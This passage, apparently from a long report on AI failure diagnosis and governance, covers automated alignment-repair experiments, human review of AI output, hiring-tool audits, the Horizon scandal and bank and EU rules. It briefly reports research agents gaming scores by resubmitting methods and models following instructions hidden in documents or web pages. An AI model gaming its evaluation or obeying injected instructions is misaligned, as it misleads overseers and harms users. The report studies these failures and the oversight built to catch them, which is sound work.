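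In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Much of the computation also doesn't pass through the part of the model that the lens reads. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using that part still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts. If Assistant lost *Demon Slayer* through an automatic error in reading the table, the lens might show nothing unusual.

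### Repairs by trial and test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported repairs to ten kinds of failure without requiring anyone to diagnose the model first. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already built an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help (*A3*, 2026), but the August experiment was broader.

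For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and submitted it for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions, and they shared their results with each other. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to get any credit.

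The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours to devise an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

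The agents found these repairs mainly by trying changes and testing the results. Earlier explanations helped them decide what to try, because each run began with a survey of published research that included work on why the failure arises. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 29% to 21%, though that was only one run. Some of the jailbreak repairs also edited a direction that earlier interpretability research had linked to refusing requests. The agents did not need to establish what had caused the failure in the particular model they were repairing.

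This counts against Somani's claim that a firm cannot reliably repair a failure without knowing its cause, at least when the firm can measure the failure well. The measurement has to be broad, because when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the repair did not carry over to new tests. An unknown or very rare failure may have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

The side effects are less reassuring than the main result. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions, such as obeying a word limit, fell in all ten repaired models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the ten results were independent, all ten would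 fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the repairs started from the same model, so the results weren't fully independent, but a real loss still seems likely.

That is a measurable form of Somani's intervention fragility. A refund agent that becomes less sycophantic but worse at following its written policy might be no better for the retailer.

Reviewers would also have trouble checking how the agents reached their results. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of those attempts became a reported repair. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes other runs that produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, from which researchers often drew wrong conclusions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the errors that survive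 such a process will tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Hidden test questions protect against some of these errors, but only for behaviour the tests cover.

### What a deployer can use

Most of these methods need the model's weights. None provides certification in Somani's sense, so verification here means testing on a sample of cases.

| Method | Localisation | Intervention | Verification | Through a vendor's interface |
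|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Shows where information is present | None | New examples | No |
| Sparse autoencoder or model diffing | Suspect features | Only together with steering | Steering, compared with random directions | No |
| Circuit tracing | The path behind one answer | Suppressing part of the path | Only the inputs tried | No |
| Steering | A direction that influences behaviour | Temporary, often with side effects | Tests of behaviour | No |
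| Jacobian lens | Words the model is disposed to say | Removing the patterns, or training based on them | Checking whether removal reverses the repair | No |
| Further training on good examples | None | Lasting, but may cause new faults | Tests of behaviour | Only if the vendor offers it |
| Varied prompts and replay | The conditions in which the failure occurs | Changes to the prompt or surrounding system | Tests of behaviour | Yes |

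The retailer may be unable to use even the best tools in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box, but using them requires control over the raw text that the model receives or over the first words of its answer. Vendors' interfaces often accept only ordinary conversations. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs when it was limited to such conversations.

Some vendors let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples. The retailer could attempt a repair like OpenAI's this way, without seeing any weights, by supplying conversations in which the agent sympathises with a sick customer and still refuses a late refund. It could judge the result only by the agent's behaviour.

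A deployer that hosts open weights can use every tool in the table if it has the staff. It can compare the model before and after its own training, but it can do the same for the developer's training only if the developer has published both versions.

The retailer's other option is to send the vendor a few dozen pairs of conversations, identical except for the mention of illness, along with the agent's decision in each. The vendor's engineers could then compare the two versions of the model on the cases where the refunds go wrong.

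## Whether human review and audits work when reviewers cannot see causes

While the vendor's engineers investigate, the retailer depends on the staff who check the agent's refunds. The estimated loss of $8,000 a month assumes that these reviewers catch 60% of the errors, but the retailer hasn't measured how many they catch. If they caught only 20%, the loss would double to $16,000, so much of the case for governance depends on that rate.

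### What oversight policies ask of people

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees the decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Green argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

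Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. An agency can avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Another 14 emphasise that officials may override the algorithm, but people tend to override it in the wrong cases. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often made the opposite error, detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment tool recommended releasing.

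The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all other relevant information. Green thinks these conditions either do little to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. A reviewer who can't catch errors may even do harm, because the agency feels safe using a faulty system and can blame the reviewer when the system fails.

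Green cites one contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time of the decision, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Staff can check a refund against the policy at once, so Green's argument is more worrying for a firm whose AI gives advice or drafts contracts than for one whose AI handles refunds.

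A small 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that training alone doesn't protect reviewers from AI errors. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, they lowered scores on the affected cases by roughly 23 points.

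Explanations don't reliably protect reviewers either. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it. If the refund agent names the policy it relied on, instead of only offering a plausible reason, she can open the document and see that it is last year's Christmas policy.

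Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. This is fairly good news for the retailer, whose staff should be better than the agent at applying a 30-day limit.

Green wants governments to keep oversight but require agencies to justify each algorithm publicly before adopting it, and to provide evidence that their reviewers can do what the agency asks of them. The retailer could collect such evidence by slipping known errors into its reviewers' queue. If they caught 30 out of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 72%, and the monthly loss between $5,600 and $10,800. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test would overstate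 the reviewers' catch rate.

### When reviewers run out of time

Good reviewers are of limited use if work arrives faster than they can read it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main code.

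*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
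| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work mostly got a quick approval or no human review.

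The share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers did examine the AI's work. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-written. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that labeled changes were about as likely as unlabeled ones to get a human review. Labeled changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The thinner review affected the company's code in general.

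Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues reasonably treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because engineers would probably have noticed and reversed more changes if the company had been merging a lot of broken code.

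But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change, and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The revert rate misses undiscovered faults, faults that engineers repair with new code, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers would keep it high. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests (both estimates are for the level of AI use in April 2026). The study doesn't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

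If output doubles, failures increase even when the failure rate stays the same. By the same estimate, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. The results are also consistent with automated reviewers working well, or with human reviewers never having caught much. To decide between these possibilities, the company would have to plant faults and see which reviewers found them.

This was a single company with generous budgets for AI tools, but less complete evidence from elsewhere points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.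 Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people in the open-source projects it studied closed most of their AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. About two thirds of these came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and who got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The study recorded whether anyone reviewed the code, so it can't show how many errors a closer review would have caught.

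He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of code nobody reads. A retailer that doubles the number of cases its refund agent handles should plan its reviewers' time the same way.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

An auditor can spend weeks on thousands of past decisions, so an audit might catch patterns that a hurried reviewer misses. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have each tool tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

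The auditor measures results and doesn't have to find causes. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

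For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid them.

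Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Since outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a tool, they can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law.

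An employer may have good financial reasons not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published audit that revealed a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination claim for much more.

The published audits were often weak. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of them. In 83% of these audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

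Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 25 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.9. But if all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 45 of 125 women, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that in this kind of worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios they could test might fall below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

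Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The rules also let auditors use test data when they lack enough real data, and some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't detect bias in a real tool.

Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit of results can therefore find possible problems without examining how a tool works, but it can't show an employer what to fix. A low ratio might come from the model, the employer's cut-off score, or a job advertisement that attracted few qualified applicants from one group.

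Enforcement was also poor. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

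The department's staff missed these problems while reading published documents, so better access to the algorithms wouldn't have helped. They had a workbook for such reviews and could consult a city technology office, but according to the Comptroller, they used neither.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. The division should give the department more people able to judge an audit, though they will also have to police prices, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the city had only partially followed the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations about the city's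 own AI.

### Whether better-governed firms have fewer failures

Defenders of governance could answer that these are examples of governance done badly, and that firms that do it well have fewer or smaller failures. This may be true, but no good independent study appears to show it.

Companies that sell governance and security products publish surveys that seem to support the claim. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025 found that 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of organisations with no such incident also lacked those controls. If that share was also 97%, the controls made no measurable difference. The survey also concerns security breaches, so it offers little evidence about failures in ordinary use.

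Comparing how many failures firms report could even make good governance look harmful. Suppose one firm's AI fails 50 times a year and the firm notices 80% of the failures, while another firm's AI fails 100 times and that firm notices 20%. The first firm will report 40 failures and the second 20.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements, ranging from rules on sentencing tools to AI developers' voluntary commitments, and concluded that disclosure becomes less useful as AI grows more capable relative to its overseers. But Rost was the only rater and assessed institutions rather than the number of failures. Rost acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may also be weaker for reasons unrelated to capability.

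A convincing study would count failures independently of what firms report, and compare similar firms before and after some of them adopted a particular control. Without such a study, the retailer could test its own controls by sending a random half of the agent's cases to reviewers for a month, then having the finance team look for wrong refunds in both halves. At the usual error rate, the agent would make about 250 errors in each half. If the reviewers catch 60% of them, the finance team should find about 100 wrong refunds in the reviewed half and 250 in the other.

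### When the supplier knew

Fujitsu knew of faults in Horizon, the accounting system it supplied and ran for the British Post Office, and the Post Office failed to act on that knowledge. Horizon, which the Post Office introduced from 1999, didn't use AI. It sometimes showed that a branch was short of money when it wasn't. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters, who ran branches as independent businesses, pay for these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

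A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, eventually sued. In his 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that its original version was "not remotely robust".

Fujitsu's engineers had identified some of these faults years earlier and kept a log of known errors. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, came from another company's component and could make transfers within a branch go wrong. In 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem "has been around for years".

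In 2010, staff from both organisations met to discuss a different fault, which had left the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. The meeting notes, quoted in the judgment, include a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but the Post Office continued to prosecute.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

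The sub-postmasters were in much the same position as a deployer without access to a vendor's model. They could see a shortfall on the screen but not the records that might explain it. English courts could presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held much of that evidence.

Better diagnosis might have cleared some people sooner, since Fujitsu hadn't understood every fault. But it would have done little good while the Post Office treated known faults as a threat to its prosecutions. The accused needed a right to see the error log, and the Post Office needed somebody with the independence and authority to stop a case. Both are matters of governance. (OpenAI had a less deliberate version of this problem before the Hugging Face intrusion.)

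The retailer's vendor may also know of faults that it hasn't announced. The contract should entitle the retailer to be told of any known faults that could affect its refunds, and the retailer should decide in advance who will act on them. If the vendor reports that the model sometimes misreads delivery dates, that person should be able to halt the agent's refusals the same day and have staff recheck the requests it has already turned down.

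## What regulators expect of firms that cannot explain their models

The retailer has to bargain with its vendor for notice of known faults. If it were an American bank, an examiner might ask whether its contract provides for such notice, who can halt the agent, and whether anyone could reconstruct what the agent did. Banks have long worked under detailed guidance about models whose mistakes cost money, so that guidance is a good place to check whether regulators require firms to explain why a model fails or accept limits on its use instead.

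### American banks since April 2026

For fifteen years the main American text on model risk management was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It came long before chatbots, but firms would have struggled to meet it with an opaque model, partly because staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs didn't make sense. A 2021 handbook for OCC examiners was more explicit. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

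Neither text is still in force. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook's booklet on the same day.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management, such as inadequate testing, breaks the law or is an unsafe or unsound practice.

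The new guidance also makes explanation optional. The agencies accept that studying a model's theory may be impractical, and suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. When a model performs worse than expected, they say the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. The bank could do any of these without learning why the model got worse, much as the delivery firm retrained its model when the cause was a change in the map data.

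SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (which produces content such as text and images) and agentic AI (which takes actions) in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that answers questions about them. For anything outside its scope, the agencies tell banks to use their ordinary risk management and governance practices to choose controls.

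Commentators disagree about how to read the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* reads the exclusion as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework, and argues that banks still have to govern it. The footnote supports the second reading, though it gives banks little idea of how to govern a chatbot well.

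The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by mid-November. The FDIC did publish a request for information that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' technology. FedScoop also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers.

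Supervisors are already questioning banks without waiting for the consultation. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, describes the three agencies asking what limits a bank places on its AI agents, who approves their actions, whether the bank can track and audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down. These questions concern safeguards and records, and nobody quoted in the report mentions being asked how the bank would find out why an agent had gone wrong.

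### A framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for bank examiners issued on 4 November, partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left. It creates no new requirements for banks. The American government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including ordinary customer-service bots. The OCC prepared the guide with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

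Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls should depend on what could happen if a system fails, and sophistication matters less. The OCC points out that a simple agent with permission to move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to sort systems into four tiers of risk:

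- the consequences of a decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or on the bank's finances
- autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- explainability
- provenance, meaning where the system came from

Explainability is one of seven factors here, and it has a narrow meaning. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners consider whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet the bank's legal duties, such as telling applicants why the bank refused them credit.

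The OCC framework's section on resilience covers a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures. It does not list localising or explaining the fault, the two steps that make up most of diagnosis. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* mentions safeguards that would be familiar to Narayanan and Kapoor: least-privilege permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallback processes.

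The OCC recognises some of the weaknesses of controlling a system from outside. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the agency's warning that an AI system can do harm while technically running normally. A monitor that checks only whether the system is up will miss this. Conventional validation may also be inadequate for systems that change often and give different answers to the same prompt. Human reviewers need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, since otherwise their review is only a formality. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

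Guidance for banks focuses more on recording what an AI system did than on explaining why. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions among the practices banks should consider. Lawyers advising banks give a more detailed list of evidence to preserve. It covers inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes, which is close to a full trace.

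After an AI system fails, the OCC suggests that the bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. This would be hard to do without a diagnosis. Suppose a chatbot has been quoting the wrong overdraft fee to some customers. If the bank knows that the error comes from an old list of fees, it can search the traces for conversations in which the chatbot retrieved that list. If it doesn't know the cause, it may have to check every conversation about fees. At two minutes each, 200,000 conversations would take one person nearly four years. Software could narrow the search, but someone would then have to check for conversations it had missed.

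### Why older rules imply explanation

Regulators elsewhere mostly wrote their rules on models before banks used language models. In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that most of the texts assume that models can be explained, though few mention explainability.

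A board has to understand its bank's models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who had no part in building the model must judge whether its design is conceptually sound as well as whether its predictions have been accurate. All of this is straightforward for a scorecard. For a network with billions of weights, the bank can document how it trained or bought the model, but it can't write down the logic behind a particular applicant's rejection.

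The idea that a bank should understand its models goes back at least to 2001, when the Basel Committee first proposed letting banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The committee warned that estimates from a black box that a bank's staff didn't understand well would not inspire confidence.

The difficulty grows because banks must validate riskier models more often and more thoroughly. A bank rates each model's risk by factors such as its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the importance of its use and its possible effect on customers. Complexity raises an opaque model's rating, and the British rules count a lack of explainability as a source of complexity. So the bank faces the strictest requirements on the models that have the most trouble meeting them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic.

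A bank has more reason to examine a model it doesn't understand than one it does. But the extra work may consist of asking the same unanswerable question more often. Adding validators doesn't help if none of them can establish the model's logic, and the bank might do better to spend the money testing the model with unusual cases.

National rules differ in whose understanding they emphasize. Britain's 2023 principles require banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. A Canadian draft from the same year called for validators to ensure that the people concerned can understand the model. Canada published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Singapore's principles for financial firms focus on customers, who should be able to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and request a review.

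Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a bank could explain a rejection to a customer by telling her, for example, that it would have granted the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. She would then know what would have changed the decision. But a bank trying to find out why its model began rejecting twice as many people in March might learn from a thousand such statements only that the model had started to require higher incomes.

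### Trading explanation for limits

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting firms use some models that fall short of the standard for explanation. Such a model would have to be unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones, and its shortfall would have to be limited. The regulator would also consider how risky the use was.

In exchange, the firm would accept other controls. It might have to install a circuit breaker, monitor the model's outputs continuously and test often whether its answers are stable, sometimes with outside testers. If using the model could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to stop as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

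This regulatory approach relies on the same argument as the case for governance and has the same weakness. The evidence that a model is "significantly better" comes from tested cases, and Epic's sepsis tool also looked better until hospitals used it. A regulator would also probably need to understand a good deal about a model to tell that it falls only slightly short of being explainable. The BIS paper concedes that supervisors will need more expertise to judge what firms submit.

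The proposal is most precise about capital, the money a bank must raise from its owners and similar sources so that it can absorb losses. A bank weights its loans by risk and must hold capital in proportion to the total. It can use a standard formula for the weights or, with permission, its own model. Because a bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe, the Basel III rules set an output floor:

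weighted total = the larger of (model's total) and (floor × standard total)

The ordinary floor is 72.5% of the standard formula's total. If the formula gives a bank a total of $100 billion and its own model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. At the basic minimum of 8%, it must hold $5.8 billion in capital, compared with $4.8 billion if it could rely on the model alone.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for models that a bank cannot fully explain, or allowing such models only for certain kinds of loan. If the floor were 85%, an invented figure, the bank would need $6.8 billion. Suppose the model is wrong and the correct total is $80 billion, which calls for $6.4 billion. With no floor, the bank would be $1.6 billion short. The ordinary floor would reduce the shortfall to $0.6 billion, and the stricter floor would eliminate it.

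Like the cap on refunds, the floor limits how much a mistake can cost, even if nobody knows why the model was wrong. But if the model was right all along, the stricter floor ties up $2 billion for nothing. The floor also depends on a standard formula that is roughly right. Banks have one for the risk of loans, but there's no equivalent for the quality of a chatbot's advice.

International guidance for insurers follows a similar order of preference. In a July 2025 paper on AI, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors recommends that supervisors require insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' outcomes, especially where customers or the insurer's solvency are at stake. Where the risk is high or the tools for explaining a model are poor, the insurer could consider a simpler model. If it keeps a model it can't explain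 well enough, it should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them. A system that can't be trusted in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

The insurers' guidance recommends trying a simpler model before relying on guardrails, which is close to Rudin's advice. This approach makes sense for pricing car insurance, where the data come in tables. But there may be no simple model that can read a handwritten claim, in which case the insurer will depend on human reviewers, whose record is mixed.

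### Bought models

Most firms don't build the language models they use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which about half of the responding British financial firms reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies, because they had bought models from others. The firms assessed themselves, so they may have overstated their understanding. For example, a vendor's clear presentation can lead a firm to believe that it understands a product.

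Regulators expect very different things of a bank that can't see inside a model it bought. Under SR 11-7, an American bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and observing the output, as the retailer does with its paired conversations. Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one. Neither method requires access to the vendor's weights.

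Japan's 2021 principles allow a bank to validate a model bought from a vendor using the best information available. This is realistic, but it rewards vendors for withholding information, because the bank has less to check when the vendor discloses less.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates took the opposite view in its standards of November 2022, under which a bank must not consider a purchased model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Read literally, this would rule out every large language model on the market, because even their developers don't fully understand them. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so the central bank presumably had other products in mind. The rule does at least give vendors a reason to explain their models, because they lose sales if they don't.

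SR 26-2 falls between these positions. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends that the bank understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

For generative AI, the OCC's framework places more emphasis on the vendor contract. A bank should consider whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes, who is responsible for errors, and whether the bank has the right to monitor, test, restrict or stop the system. Hiring a vendor doesn't generally relieve the bank of responsibility, even when the vendor has built its product on another company's model. A bank may therefore have to answer for a developer with which it has no contract.

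### The European duty to investigate

The EU's AI Act goes further than the banking rules in requiring firms to look for causes. Its heaviest duties apply to systems classed as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. An AI agent that handles a shop's refunds isn't among them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

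A high-risk system must log events automatically. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer monitors the system in use, and if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

A provider that learns of such a danger must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, if there is one. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A provider that can't find a correction can therefore contain the system instead, but it must still investigate.

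After a serious incident, the provider usually has up to 15 days to report. It must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider can establish this without knowing why the system failed. A hospital, for example, may be sure that an AI system's wrong answer harmed a patient and have no idea why the system gave it. The Act addresses the reason for the failure afterwards, when the provider has to investigate further. Before it informs the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

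The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its transparency chapter includes a form listing what developers should document, which gives firms that build on those models somewhat more information. Under another chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should include a root-cause analysis when they report a serious incident. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards.

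This request is demanding compared with other rules, but it doesn't extend to the model's internals. A developer could report that an agent had followed instructions hidden in a web page and that a filter had missed them. That would identify a root cause as the code uses the term, and would be enough to improve the filter. It wouldn't explain why the model followed instructions from an untrusted source, or predict which other untrusted sources it would follow.

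### Cause, safeguard or record

The table sorts the main rules by what they require of firms. In the second column, "cause" means finding out why a system failed, which is more than explaining a decision to a customer.

| Rule | Cause | Safeguard | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bank guidance, April 2026 (not enforceable, excludes generative and agentic AI) | Not required | Validation, monitoring, limits on use | Model inventory and documentation |
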